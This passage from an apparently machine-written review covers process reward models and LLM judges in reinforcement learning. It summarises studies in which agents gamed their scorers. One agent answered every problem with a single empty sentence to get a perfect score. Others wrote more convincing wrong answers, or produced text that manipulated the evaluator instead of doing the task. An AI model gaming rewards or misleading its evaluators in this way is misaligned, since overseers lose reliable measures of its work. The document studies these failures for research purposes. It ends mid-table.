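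$$\Delta R = R(\text{edited}) - R(\text{original}).$$

One step in the face mask problem is "3 × 2 = 6, so he uses 6 masks a day." A coach should give the same score to "He changes masks twice on each of 3 trips, which makes 6 a day" and a much lower score to "3 × 2 = 5, so he uses 5 masks a day." A coach has to pass both tests, because one that gives every step 0.5 passes the first, and one that lowers its score after any change passes the second.

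For the dodecagon, a researcher could write a draft that states the correct fact about diameters without first making the mistake, and gets stuck at the same point. If this draft scored well below 0.8, the coach would be rewarding the display of an error and a recovery. For the grid, the researcher could correct the false premise and leave the rest of the plan unchanged. If the score rose only from 0.6 to 0.7, that would mean it hardly depended on whether the premise was true. Li and colleagues report no tests of this kind.

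### Eight kinds of edit

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on two learned coaches with about 7 billion parameters each. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, one of the coaches from Zhang and colleagues' work, was trained to judge whether each step is correct. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B estimates the chance of success. The researchers compared the scores of ProcessBench solutions before and after editing, using GPT-4o for most of the kinds of edit described below. They took the lowest step score as the solution's score for the Qwen coach and the last step score for the Skywork coach.

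| Edit | Should the score fall? | Qwen coach, mean change | Skywork coach, mean change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase a step | No | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make it wordier | No | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make it shorter | No | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder the text within a step | No | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Pair the solution with an unrelated question | Yes | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question | Yes | −0.85 | −0.45 |
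| Add a false assumption | Yes | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Remove the question | Unclear | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Changes of wording barely affected either coach's scores. Of the changes to logic, altered numbers and false assumptions strongly affected the Qwen coach's scores, while an unrelated question affected them much less. All three affected the Skywork coach's scores less than the Qwen coach's.

The most striking failures occur when a solution is paired with an unrelated question. In one example, the solution calculates how far Jeff walks to work and back, but the question is about the length of a red rope. None of the solution's steps help answer the question, so a good coach should score it near zero.

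The paper's text and table contradict each other on unrelated questions. According to the text, the Skywork coach reliably penalises them, with most score changes clustered around −0.8, while the Qwen coach leaves its scores nearly unchanged. But the table shows larger changes for the Qwen coach. It gives Skywork's changes a mean of −0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so at most about 15% of the scores could have fallen by 0.8 or more. The table's figures for Skywork are also identical for unrelated and removed questions, which may be a copying error. Whether the text or the table is right, at least one coach often gave a high score to a solution to a different problem.

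The reported results on false assumptions also conflict. A figure caption says that the Qwen coach misses them, but a mean score change of −0.78 suggests that it catches most of them. The text describes a split, in which many scores fall by a full point and many others hardly move. The mean would fit this split if about four in five scores fell to nearly zero.

Some of the Skywork coach's apparent failures may arise because it was trained to estimate the chance of reaching the right answer. In the paper's example of a false assumption, someone inserts "Assuming that a and b are both greater than 20" into a solution about remainders. If no later step uses the assumption, the solution still reaches the right answer, so an estimate of its chance of success should barely fall. This doesn't explain failures on questions whose numbers were changed, because the old solution no longer answers the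 new question.

How the edits were checked may also have affected the results. GPT-4o checked whether each edit had done what it was meant to do, and people reviewed only the pairs whose scores changed by more than 0.5. If a supposed corruption did no real damage and the score rightly did not change, no person reviewed it, which would make the coaches seem worse at logic than they are. Conversely, reviewers could remove a harmless-looking rewording only if it caused a large change, which would make the coaches seem slightly steadier than they are.

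The size of a drop is also hard to judge without the starting score. A drop of 0.32 removes 80% of a score of 0.4 but only about a third of a score of 0.95. This matters for ProcessBench because it contains many flawed solutions, which a good coach would already score low.

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current coaches work as "fluency detectors rather than reasoning verifiers", partly because of what happened when they trained agents on the scores. The edits alone support a narrower conclusion, since a coach that only detected fluency wouldn't cut its score by 0.85 when someone changes the numbers in a question. The table does show that insensitivity to wording is a poor guide to sensitivity to logic, because two coaches with nearly identical results on wording can differ widely on logic.

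### How much the question matters

An agent's solution can be internally consistent and still answer the wrong question. Suppose an agent misreads the mask problem and writes that the man goes out twice a day. It then calculates that two changes per trip make 4 masks a day, and 8 masks in two days. Each line follows from the one before, so a coach can find the mistake only by comparing the solution with the question.

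*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested how much reward models rely on the question. Each model chose the best of several solutions, then chose again with the question removed or replaced. The table shows the average accuracy of the chosen answers on four mathematics benchmarks. The Skywork coaches chose among 16 solutions from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the Llama models chose among 8 solutions from a much weaker model.

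| Reward model | No selection | Correct question | No question | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork coach, 1.5B | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
| Skywork coach, 7B | 64.4% | 67.4% | 67.2% | 64.7% |
| Llama coach, 8B | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |
| Llama outcome model, 8B | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |

Removing the question lowered performance by 0.2 to 3 points. Xu and colleagues infer that the models' scores depend mainly on whether a solution is internally consistent, and that understanding the problem matters less than people assume.

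The losses look larger as a share of what selection had gained. The smaller Skywork coach had added only 2.1 points and lost 0.4 of them, and the Llama models lost between a fifth and a third of their gains. Still, most of the benefit remained without the question.

The models may still use the question when they have it. Most solutions repeat the important facts, so a reader who sees "Jeff walks 3 miles to work and 3 miles back" can guess most of the question. Giving the models the wrong question did much more damage than giving them none. It eliminated the Llama models' gains and nearly all of the larger Skywork coach's, so these models must use the question at least some of the time.

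Xu and colleagues and Tiwari and colleagues both found that, at least on grade-school problems, altering a question's numbers changed scores more than replacing the whole question, even though an unrelated question is a bigger mismatch. This may be because the coach checks for contradictions. A solution that uses 3 miles contradicts "Jeff's work is 8 miles away" but not a question about a rope, so in the second case the coach may judge the solution alone. An agent that copies the numbers correctly but misunderstands the question could then get a high score.

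A coach can give a high score to a step that contradicts itself. In *Causal Reward Adjustment*, Song, Song and colleagues (2025) show a solution whose third step introduces the constraints 5 ≤ x ≤ −5 and 4 ≤ y ≤ −4, which no numbers satisfy. A learned coach gave the step 0.973, and the solution went on to a wrong answer. The constraints look like sensible ones, such as −5 ≤ x ≤ 5, with the ends swapped. Song and colleagues attribute such scores to text patterns, including style, step length and common phrases, that went with high labels in the coach's training data.

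Song and colleagues say that incorrect steps with high scores made up 49.5% of all error cases in their experiments, but further examples in their appendix cast doubt on that figure. They say that one solution wrongly claims two lines are perpendicular and that another drops a minus sign. Neither mistake appears in the solutions as printed, and both solutions reach the right answer. If the researchers labelled other steps in the same way, some of the steps they counted as errors were correct and deserved their high scores.

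### Longer steps

Tiwari and colleagues' near-zero result for wordiness conflicts with an earlier test. *CoLD* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lengthened solution steps without changing their meaning, either by duplicating text or by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them more wordily. The same learned coach consistently scored the longer versions higher than the originals. The paper suggests that extremely short steps are often wrong because they leave out the reasoning, so a coach could learn to treat length as a sign of correctness.

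Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflict. They used different coaches, and duplicating text is a cruder change than adding a few words of explanation, so one may affect a coach's scores when the other doesn't. Tiwari and colleagues also measured the score of a whole solution, taken from either its lowest or its last step. If padding raises a middle step from 0.8 to 0.9 while the lowest step stays at 0.6, the Qwen coach's score for the solution doesn't change. If the step scores were simply added, as in MAPPA, the same padding would increase the return by 0.1.

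The solutions that coaches choose provide indirect evidence that they favour length. When Qwen2.5-Math-PRM chose among 16 solutions, its choices averaged 440 tokens. After CoLD corrected its scores for length, its choices averaged 274 tokens, and their accuracy rose from 59.5% to 61.7%. Any correction that penalises length will favour shorter solutions, but accuracy should have fallen if the coach had picked the longer ones because they were better.

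Prompted models can have the same preference. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) defines verbosity bias as favouring longer answers even when they are less clear or accurate. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that a model without a reasoning phase had an average consistency of 73.86 when researchers changed the length of the answers it was judging. If that figure is the percentage of verdicts that stayed the same, about a quarter changed. The model was more consistent when it reasoned first.

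Li and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for length may have affected MAPPA's scores, but they didn't measure it. The length limit in the coach's prompt might offset this preference when a draft is close to 4,000 tokens, but it gives no reason to prefer a 500-token draft to an equally good one of 1,500.

### The look of careful thought

The dodecagon draft received praise for self-correction. Checking an assumption is good reasoning, but an agent can also write the words that usually accompany a check without checking anything, and such praise could reward that too. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that phrases imitating a pause for thought significantly influenced the verdicts of reasoning models used as judges, an effect it calls "superficial reflection bias".

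A reasoning phase may help with some biases but not with the bias toward imitation reflection. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* found improvements on every bias it tested, including the order and length of answers, but it didn't test imitation reflection. A model that has learned to reconsider its own answers may also have learned to associate the language of reconsidering with correct answers.

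*Towards Evaluting Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* (2025) describes a direct test for this. The researchers had a model write short arguments for wrong answers. Some imitated reflection by starting with a first thought, which could be correct, then appearing to weigh the evidence and settling on the wrong answer. This is the reverse of the dodecagon draft, where the agent replaced a false belief with a true one. A coach that gave both the same credit for self-correction would be scoring the change of mind, whether or not it was an improvement.

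In an extreme case, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that some judges accepted a nearly empty opening to a line of reasoning as a correct answer, even when they had a reference answer to compare it with.

### A preference for familiar writing

Researchers have also asked whether models favour their own writing, a bias known as *self-preference*. The bias is hard to measure because a strong model's own answers may deserve their higher scores.

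A judge that can't solve a difficult problem may accept its own wrong answer because it can't see the mistake, and it might accept another model's wrong answer just as readily. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a wrong answer by a model of similar ability, and counts only the excess as self-preference. If a judge accepted 40% of its own wrong answers and 37% of the other model's, only 3 percentage points would count.

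In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each chose 20 story elements from the same list of 200, and did this 30 times. The same models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made each one. Every selection used the same prewritten sentences, so a judge couldn't favour its own phrasing.

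Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. Chae and colleagues then adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same few scores. The remaining self-preference was 0.003 points, effectively zero. With those two judges included, the estimate was 0.18 points, but it was no longer significant when the analysis allowed the effect to differ between judges.

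Labels had a clearer effect. When Chae and colleagues told a judge that a selection was its own, the average score was about 0.4 points higher than when they attributed the same selection to another model, whether or not the label was true. MAPPA's prompt identifies agents by role, not by model, so it doesn't give the coach such a label.

Results differ for ordinary text. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than other judges ranked them. The two GPT judges had the largest bias, although their answers came only second and fourth overall. The size of this bias depended on the measure. Comparing ranks avoids treating half a point from a generous judge as equal to half a point from a strict one.

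Style could explain why these findings differ. Self-preference appeared when judges read full answers and disappeared when every model had to use the same sentences. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) also found that a response's style influences self-preference. But the tasks were very different, and medical answers vary in content as well as style, so this explanation still needs a test that changes only the style.

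A coach's preference for a familiar style matters even if the coach never scores its own writing. MAPPA's coach is a Gemini model and its agents are based on Qwen, so strict self-preference can't arise at the start of training. But an agent's style can change as it trains, and if the coach gives higher scores to drafts that read like Gemini's, the agent can raise its score by writing more like Gemini, whether or not its mathematics improves. A coach and agent from the same family could have this problem from the start, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models of their own family.

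## What agents learn when they are trained on a coach's scores

A rising score can reflect better work or reward hacking. Researchers tell the two apart by comparing the score with a measure not used in training, such as the share of final answers that match an answer key.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) trained reward models to imitate a "gold standard" evaluator, trained agents on the reward models' scores, and used the evaluator to check the agents' real progress. Performance improved and then got worse while the reward kept rising, a pattern called *overoptimisation*. According to Tiwari and colleagues' summary of the results, larger reward models delayed the decline but did not prevent it. The size of the agent mattered less. According to Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, agents with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters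 overoptimised about equally.

### Why training finds errors that fixed tests miss

A fixed test measures a coach on text collected beforehand. If the coach misjudges a kind of step that makes up only one in a thousand steps, the error will barely change its test score. In training, the agent produces the text, and each update makes the agent produce more of whatever scored well.

Suppose an agent working on the mask problem writes three kinds of step. Sound steps make up 30% and score 0.7. Steps with a mistake make up 69.9% and score 0.3. The remaining 0.1% are empty remarks such as "Let's think about the masks", which score 1.0 because they contain no mistake. Suppose also that each round of training multiplies the probability of each kind by $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its score, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%.

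| Rounds of training | Sound steps | Steps with a mistake | Empty remarks | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 69.9% | 0.1% | 0.42 |
| 10 | 90.1% | 3.8% | 6.0% | 0.70 |
| 20 | 42.6% | 0.0% | 57.3% | 0.87 |
| 30 | 3.6% | 0.0% | 96.4% | 0.99 |

The coach ranks sound steps above mistaken ones throughout training, and the agent improves a great deal over the first ten rounds. But one rare misjudgement by the coach is enough to make the agent almost stop doing mathematics by round 30, when its average score is the highest yet.

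In practice, the algorithm can only reinforce text that the agent happens to write, so an exploit may appear late in training or not at all.

### Two learned coaches as the only reward

Besides testing two learned coaches on edited solutions, Tiwari and colleagues trained two agents on the scores of learned coaches. They started both agents from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, used AIME 2024 problems, and gave no reward for correct answers. One agent trained on scores from Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, and the other on scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

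With the Skywork coach, the agent learned to write elaborate solutions that were wrong. Its average score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while its accuracy never got above 3% or 4%.

With the Qwen coach, the score reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The agent answered every problem with the same sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no error, like the polite, empty replies in Cheng and colleagues' runs, and no further steps follow that could lower the solution's minimum score.

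A direct attack on the coaches had suggested the opposite. Tiwari and colleagues searched for up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of eight flawed solutions. The search raised the average score from the small Skywork coach from 0.24 to 0.95, mostly with formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus". The same tokens raised the scores of eight solutions to 2025 problems from 0.31 to 0.92. The search failed against the Qwen coach, whose average score dropped from 0.66 to 0.44.

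The Qwen coach looked much safer on that evidence, but the search could only add tokens to a flawed solution, so the flawed steps remained and kept the minimum score low. A robustness test covers only the changes its designer allows. Training did not restrict the agent to those changes, so it could leave out the solution altogether.

### How much of the gain was style

To find out what the Skywork coach had been rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained agent's solutions to AIME 2025 problems and scored them again. The untrained agent's solutions averaged 0.246, the trained agent's 0.641, and the reworded versions 0.472. The share of the gain that disappeared with the wording is

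$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} = \frac{0.169}{0.395} \approx 43\%.$$

The remaining 57% of the gain, called the content component, doesn't measure improvement in mathematics, because rewording a solution keeps its false claims and the order of its steps, and the coach may overrate those too. Accuracy on the training problems is below 4%, so correct reasoning can explain very little of the gain.

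Selection can explain why this drop of 0.169 is so much larger than the earlier result, in which rewording a ProcessBench solution lowered a Skywork coach's score by only 0.02 on average. A score can be modelled as the coach's rating of the content plus a small bonus or penalty for the wording. Across ordinary solutions, the bonuses and penalties roughly cancel out, so rewording changes the average score little. Training reinforces the attempts that received bonuses, so after many updates most solutions have wording that earns a bonus, and rewording removes it.

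The comparison also uses two different coaches, Skywork's 7-billion-parameter model for the ProcessBench edits and its 1.5-billion-parameter model for the training run. The token attack barely raised the larger model's scores, from 0.32 to 0.39 at most on the 2025 problems, so the smaller model may be more sensitive to wording even in ordinary text.

Rewording the untrained agent's solutions would have helped to show how much of the gain is due to style, but Tiwari and colleagues don't report doing so. If rewording lowers every solution's score by 0.05, the share due to style falls from 43% to 30%.

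Accuracy may also have stayed flat because AIME problems are very hard for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The paper's text doesn't give the agent's accuracy before training, but if 2% of its attempts were correct, a group of eight would contain no correct solution 85% of the time, and even a perfect reward would have had little to reinforce. There were only 30 problems, and no comparison run rewarded correct answers. So the Skywork run is good evidence that the score can rise without any improvement in accuracy, but weaker evidence that the coach kept accuracy from improving. The Qwen run is easier to interpret, because the agent stopped trying to solve the problems.

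Neither run is much evidence of what happens when training combines a coach's scores with a check on the answer. The collapse in Gao and colleagues' training is better evidence, since they also rewarded correct answers.

### Rising scores in two less usual settings

In *Advancing Reasoning in Diffusion Language Models with Denoising Process Rewards*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion language model, which starts with a row of masked tokens and fills them in over many passes instead of writing from left to right. They added scores from a learned coach with 7 billion parameters to a standard outcome reward. On MATH, the coach's score rose steadily while accuracy fell.

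The table below compares the agents with and without the coach at three maximum output lengths, in tokens.

| Reward | MATH, 128 | MATH, 256 | MATH, 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.0% | 32.4% | 36.2% |
| Outcome only | 33.2% | 37.2% | 39.2% |
| Outcome and learned coach | 30.8% | 36.0% | 36.0% |

These results come from the best checkpoint in each run, so they leave out most of the later decline. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, adding the coach raised or lowered accuracy by about a point or less.

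This coach had been trained on complete solutions with clearly marked steps, but here it scored the diffusion model's output, into which the researchers had inserted step markers at every sixteenth pass. The coach often returned no valid number, and the researchers replaced each missing score with a zero. An agent could therefore raise its average score just by producing text that the coach could process. The result shows what happens when a coach scores unfamiliar text, but the invalid scores make it impossible to tell how much of the rise came from exploiting the coach's judgement.

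*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a similar divergence in a model that learned to write critiques. Its process reward measured how closely its critiques matched human ones. The first version counted how many of the human points the model covered, and the model learned to write far too many critiques. The researchers then switched to a measure that also penalised irrelevant points. After long training, the model repeated identical critiques, its responses became very long, and the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell.

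### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Some of the most careful experiments use judges, which grade whole answers, instead of coaches. These experiments show how training changes the text a model writes when a language model supplies the reward, but they can't show how step scores interact with returns.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model write several answers to each GSM8K problem and judge them itself, without seeing the correct answer. Training then made the accepted answers more likely than the rejected ones. After two rounds, the judge accepted 93.8% of answers, up from 71.6%, but the share that was correct went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

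The gap between acceptance and accuracy follows from simple arithmetic. If $a$ is the share of correct answers, and the judge accepts a share $t$ of the correct ones and $f$ of the wrong ones, its acceptance rate is

$$p = a\,t + (1-a)\,f.$$

Since $t$ and $f$ can't exceed 1, the gap $p - a$ can't exceed $1 - a$. After training, about 80% of answers were wrong, and the judge accepted about 91% of those wrong answers, so roughly 73% of all answers were wrong but accepted.

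An agent that rarely makes mistakes has much less opportunity to exploit the coach's scores. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low in the main experiment by making the model answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning, and the gap after training was 0.74. When the model could reason step by step, it got 84% right before training and the gap after training was only 0.09. The main result therefore applies to agents near the limit of their ability, which is also where developers have most reason to want extra guidance.

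Zhou used a frozen copy of the original judge to test whether the judge had become more lenient or the wrong answers more convincing. The copy accepted 65% of wrong answers from before the training and 89% from after it, so the answers had become more convincing. Judges that played no part in the training also accepted more wrong answers. The rate rose from 48% to 57% for a Llama model, from 76% to 92% for a Gemma model and from 57% to 77% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The newly accepted answers were cleanly written but arithmetically wrong. They were shorter on average than earlier ones, so a preference for longer answers can't explain the increase.

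In a control run, Zhou rewarded answers that matched the answer key. Accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap between acceptance and accuracy did not change, which indicates that the judge's rewards caused the problem rather than the training algorithm.

Using a judge to pick answers, without any training, had a similar effect. On programming problems, Zhou let a judge choose among 16 candidate programs. The gap between how often the judge accepted its choice and how often the chosen program passed its tests was 0.59, up from 0.20 with a single candidate. The pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%.

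Chance affects whether an agent finds the exploit. When Zhou repeated the training with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model as both agent and judge, three of five runs showed the inflation.

### Whether a stronger judge slows the hacking

How quickly an agent learns to fool a judge could plausibly depend on the gap in ability between them, so that a given judge becomes easier to fool as the agent improves, or on the judge's quality alone. Wang tried to separate these explanations by testing 12 agent-judge pairs, which combined two agents, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, with judges of different sizes and families. The agents trained on GSM8K. Each judge saw a problem and a solution and answered yes or no to whether the final answer was correct, without reasoning first.

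The results for six judges of the smaller agent are below. AUC is the probability that, before training, the judge scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The last column is the *fooled fraction*. If the judge accepted a share $f_0$ of wrong answers at the start and $f$ late in training, it is

$$h = \frac{f - f_0}{1 - f_0}.$$

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 16% of wrong answers at first and 47% later. That rate rose by 31 of a possible 84 points, so $h$ is about 0.37.

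| Judge | AUC | Answers accepted | Answers correct | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.76 | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 0.98 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.83 | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 0.37 |

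The larger judge in each family was more robust, but size alone predicts robustness poorly, since three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters range from 0.37 to 0.85. Across all 12 pairs, judges with a higher AUC were fooled less deeply (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14).

The speed of the hacking is also evidence against the gap account. The 0.5-billion-parameter agent is further behind the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge than the larger agent is behind the 7-billion-parameter one, so under the gap account its judge should have taken at least as long to hack. Instead, the smaller agent fooled half of the possible remainder 3.5 times sooner. A second planned comparison came out the same way.

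Twelve pairs with two to four runs each are too few to settle the question, and Wang says the data can't formally separate the two accounts. Only one judge was smaller than its agent, and those two solved about the same number of problems, so the experiment provides little evidence about agents that are clearly more capable than their judges. Wang cites 2026 work by Kenton and others in which agents trained against a judge weaker than themselves and hacked it faster when it was weaker still.

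Even the best judge in the table didn't help. No pairing of agent and judge raised average accuracy on held-out problems by more than 4 points at any stage. Rewarding correct answers with the same settings raised the larger agent's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judge explains that agent's lack of improvement. Rewarding correct answers produced no clear gain for the smaller agent either, so only its large drops in accuracy under weak judges are evidence against the judge.

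The wrong answers that the judges scored highly contained ordinary mistakes. In one problem, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The agent works out all three numbers correctly but adds them up to 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge gives the answer a score of 0.82. A coach that scored each line would have to catch the error in the last line.

Wang also found that researchers can mistake a useless reward for an effective one if they measure progress by the accuracy of randomly sampled answers. The accuracy of the agents' training attempts, which were randomly sampled, rose in 11 of the 12 pairs, but the accuracy of each agent's most likely answers hardly changed. In one pair, sampled accuracy on held-out problems rose by 23 points, while the accuracy of the most likely answers rose by 3.5, which is within the margin of error. The agent had mostly become more consistent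 in giving the answers it already preferred. The run that rewarded correct answers showed the same early rise, so the rise isn't a sign of hacking.

### Judges that reason before scoring

Wang's judges gave scores without reasoning first. A judge that reasons should be harder to fool, and Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used general requests without an answer key, such as requests for essays and advice. Like Gao, Schulman and Hilton, they treated one model's scores as the gold standard. That model, gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to predict its scores, used the judges' scores to train agents, and had gpt-oss-120b grade the agents' answers to 1,000 new requests.

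Some judges gave a score directly. Others reasoned first, which they had learned from the evaluator's written reasoning. Agents trained with either kind ended up with nearly the highest possible score from the judge that trained them. With the direct judges, the score the evaluator gave the agents rose for a while and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but a penalty for drifting from the original model didn't prevent the fall. With the reasoning judges, the evaluator's score kept rising.

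This difference hardly showed when the researchers tested the judges on a fixed set of answers. The table gives each judge's agreement with the evaluator (Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied by 100) and the evaluator's final rating of the agents trained with that judge.

| Judge | Agreement | Evaluator's final score for the agents |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, direct, with the evaluator's rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
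| 4B, reasoning learned from the evaluator | 85.9 | High |
| 4B, reasoning learned by trial and error | 85.1 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the evaluator | 89.3 | High |
| 8B, reasoning learned by trial and error | 86.0 | Low |

The two 4-billion-parameter judges differed by less than a point in agreement but produced opposite results. Of all the judges, the one with the highest agreement produced agents that the evaluator scored low.

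Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from an agent based on Llama 3.1 8B and found that it consistently failed to do what the user had asked. Its outputs instead contained text that influenced the evaluator, which gave them high scores. The evaluator continued to score them highly after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target this behaviour.

The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which played no part in training the small agent that found it. On Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with a baseline model's, the agent won about 90% of the creative-writing comparisons, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85%. Agents trained from two other base models did less well. These evaluators date from 2025, and newer models may detect this particular strategy.

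The reasoning judges didn't stop the hacking. Agents trained with direct judges learned to write text that only those judges overrated, so the evaluator's scores could reveal the problem. Agents trained with reasoning judges learned to write text that both the judges and the evaluator overrated, probably because the judges had copied the evaluator's blind spots along with its reasoning. The researchers would have recorded this as a success if they hadn't read the outputs.

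The evaluator's scores improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps, then shot up when the exploit emerged. MAPPA trained its mathematics agents with a prompted coach for 106 steps, so the lack of an obvious exploit there is weak evidence that none exists. However, an exploit may also be less likely in MAPPA, because its coach scored turns rather than finished essays and a mathematics problem gives an agent less opportunity to persuade the coach.

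Fixed tests still have some value. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared judges on 931 complete attempts at phone tasks, and reports that its accuracy measures predicted how useful a judge was in reinforcement learning. AUC also correlated with the depth of hacking in Wang's experiment. As with coaches for tool use, fixed tests may be better for weeding out poor judges than for choosing among good ones, and Liu and colleagues' trained judges were mostly within a few points of each other.

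### Runs where process rewards helped

Xie and colleagues' second method computes its process reward without a coach. For each attempt, the diffusion model finishes the solution from a half-completed state. The process reward is the difference between the share of correct answers it reaches this way and the share it reaches when starting from nothing. Only attempts that already have a positive advantage receive this reward. The method never scores the text itself, so the agent can't exploit a scorer's preference for a particular style.

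On Countdown, where the model has to reach a target number using a few given numbers, outputs were limited to one of three lengths. At the shortest, 128 tokens, accuracy rose from 33.2% with outcome rewards alone to 51.6%, and at the two longer lengths it rose by about 20 points. On GSM8K the gains were between 0.3 and 2.4 points. On MATH, accuracy improved by 2.8 points at one length and fell slightly at the other two. The method needs answers that a rule can check, and each update took about half as long as with the learned coach.

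Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, tested a prompted coach on an agent with tools, and included the comparison with outcome rewards that MAPPA lacks. Their agent, based on Qwen3.5-9B, edits film trailers. It selects shots, puts them in order, cuts them to length, or, in a task called Fine Cut, adds sound and transitions. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored every turn three times, and the researchers averaged the scores. They then combined two advantages for turn $t$ of attempt $i$:

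$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{out}} + \lambda\, A_{i,t}^{\text{proc}}.$$

The first term compares the attempt's outcome with the outcomes of other attempts at the same task. The second compares the turn's score with the scores at the same turn number in those attempts, and $\lambda$ sets how much the coach's scores count.

With $\lambda$ fixed at 0.5, the agent did better than with outcome rewards alone on Fine Cut and worse on the other three tasks. Early in training, the coach's scores improved the agent's use of tools and encouraged it to look at the footage. Later, the agent's reasoning became too long, and it made redundant tool calls. The process reward kept rising while the agent completed fewer tasks and its outcome scores fell.

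The formula doesn't add up scores over turns, so the agent couldn't collect more reward simply by taking more turns. Padding must have had another cause. The coach may have scored another careful inspection above handing in the work at any given turn. The inspection would then get a positive advantage each time, and the agent would learn to put off finishing.

When Zhao and colleagues reduced $\lambda$ to zero between updates 20 and 30 of 50, the average score over all tasks reached 0.447, compared with 0.413 for outcome rewards alone and 0.284 before training. Most of the advantage over outcome rewards came from Fine Cut, the longest task, where the score was 0.293 rather than 0.201. Attempts at this task averaged more than 60 turns, so the result fits the usual argument that process rewards are most useful on long tasks.

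Some of the Fine Cut gain, however, could reflect preferences that the coach and the evaluator share, because the outcome score comes entirely from another Gemini model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. A rule computes the scores for selecting and ordering shots. Adding the coach did not improve the selection score and raised the ordering score by at most 0.052.

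## A coach that scored one type of task higher

A coach can favour a type of task as well as a style of writing. In MAPPA's data science experiment, the coach scored regression work higher than classification work. Late in training, the agents kept improving at regression while getting worse at classification. Li and colleagues suspect that the agents had learned to exploit the coach's preference. The published figures are compatible with that, but also with several more ordinary explanations.

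In a classification task, a model predicts which category something belongs to, such as whether a patient will have a stroke. In a regression task, it predicts a number, such as the price of a house.

### What happened in training

Li and colleagues trained their Data Engineer, Modeler and Analyst on 64 tasks from *DSBench* (2024) and tested them on six others, four classification and two regression. Each of the 84 training steps used 16 tasks with two attempts at each, so the agents went through all 64 tasks 21 times.

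The table shows test results at the start of training, at epoch 11 (when the overall success rate peaked), and at the end. A run seems to have counted as a success if it produced predictions the researchers could grade. The last three rows cover successful runs only. F1 combines the share of positive cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right. RMSE is the typical size of a prediction error, given here as a percentage of the range of the true values.

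| Measure | Epoch 0 | Epoch 11 | Epoch 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, successful runs | 7 of 16 (43.8%) | 9 of 16 (56.2%) | 7 of 16 (43.8%) |
| Regression, successful runs | 5 of 8 (62.5%) | 7 of 8 (87.5%) | 7 of 8 (87.5%) |
| Classification, accuracy | 0.690 | 0.889 | 0.889 |
| Classification, F1 | 0.288 | 0.309 | 0.263 |
| Regression, RMSE | 9.8% | 9.5% | 8.0% |

Li and colleagues also compared the coach's scores for regression and classification tasks. The differences are given as the average regression score minus the average classification score, in points out of ten.

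| Point in training | Gap for the Data Engineer | Gap for the Modeler | Gap for the Analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.15 | 0.51 | 1.80 |
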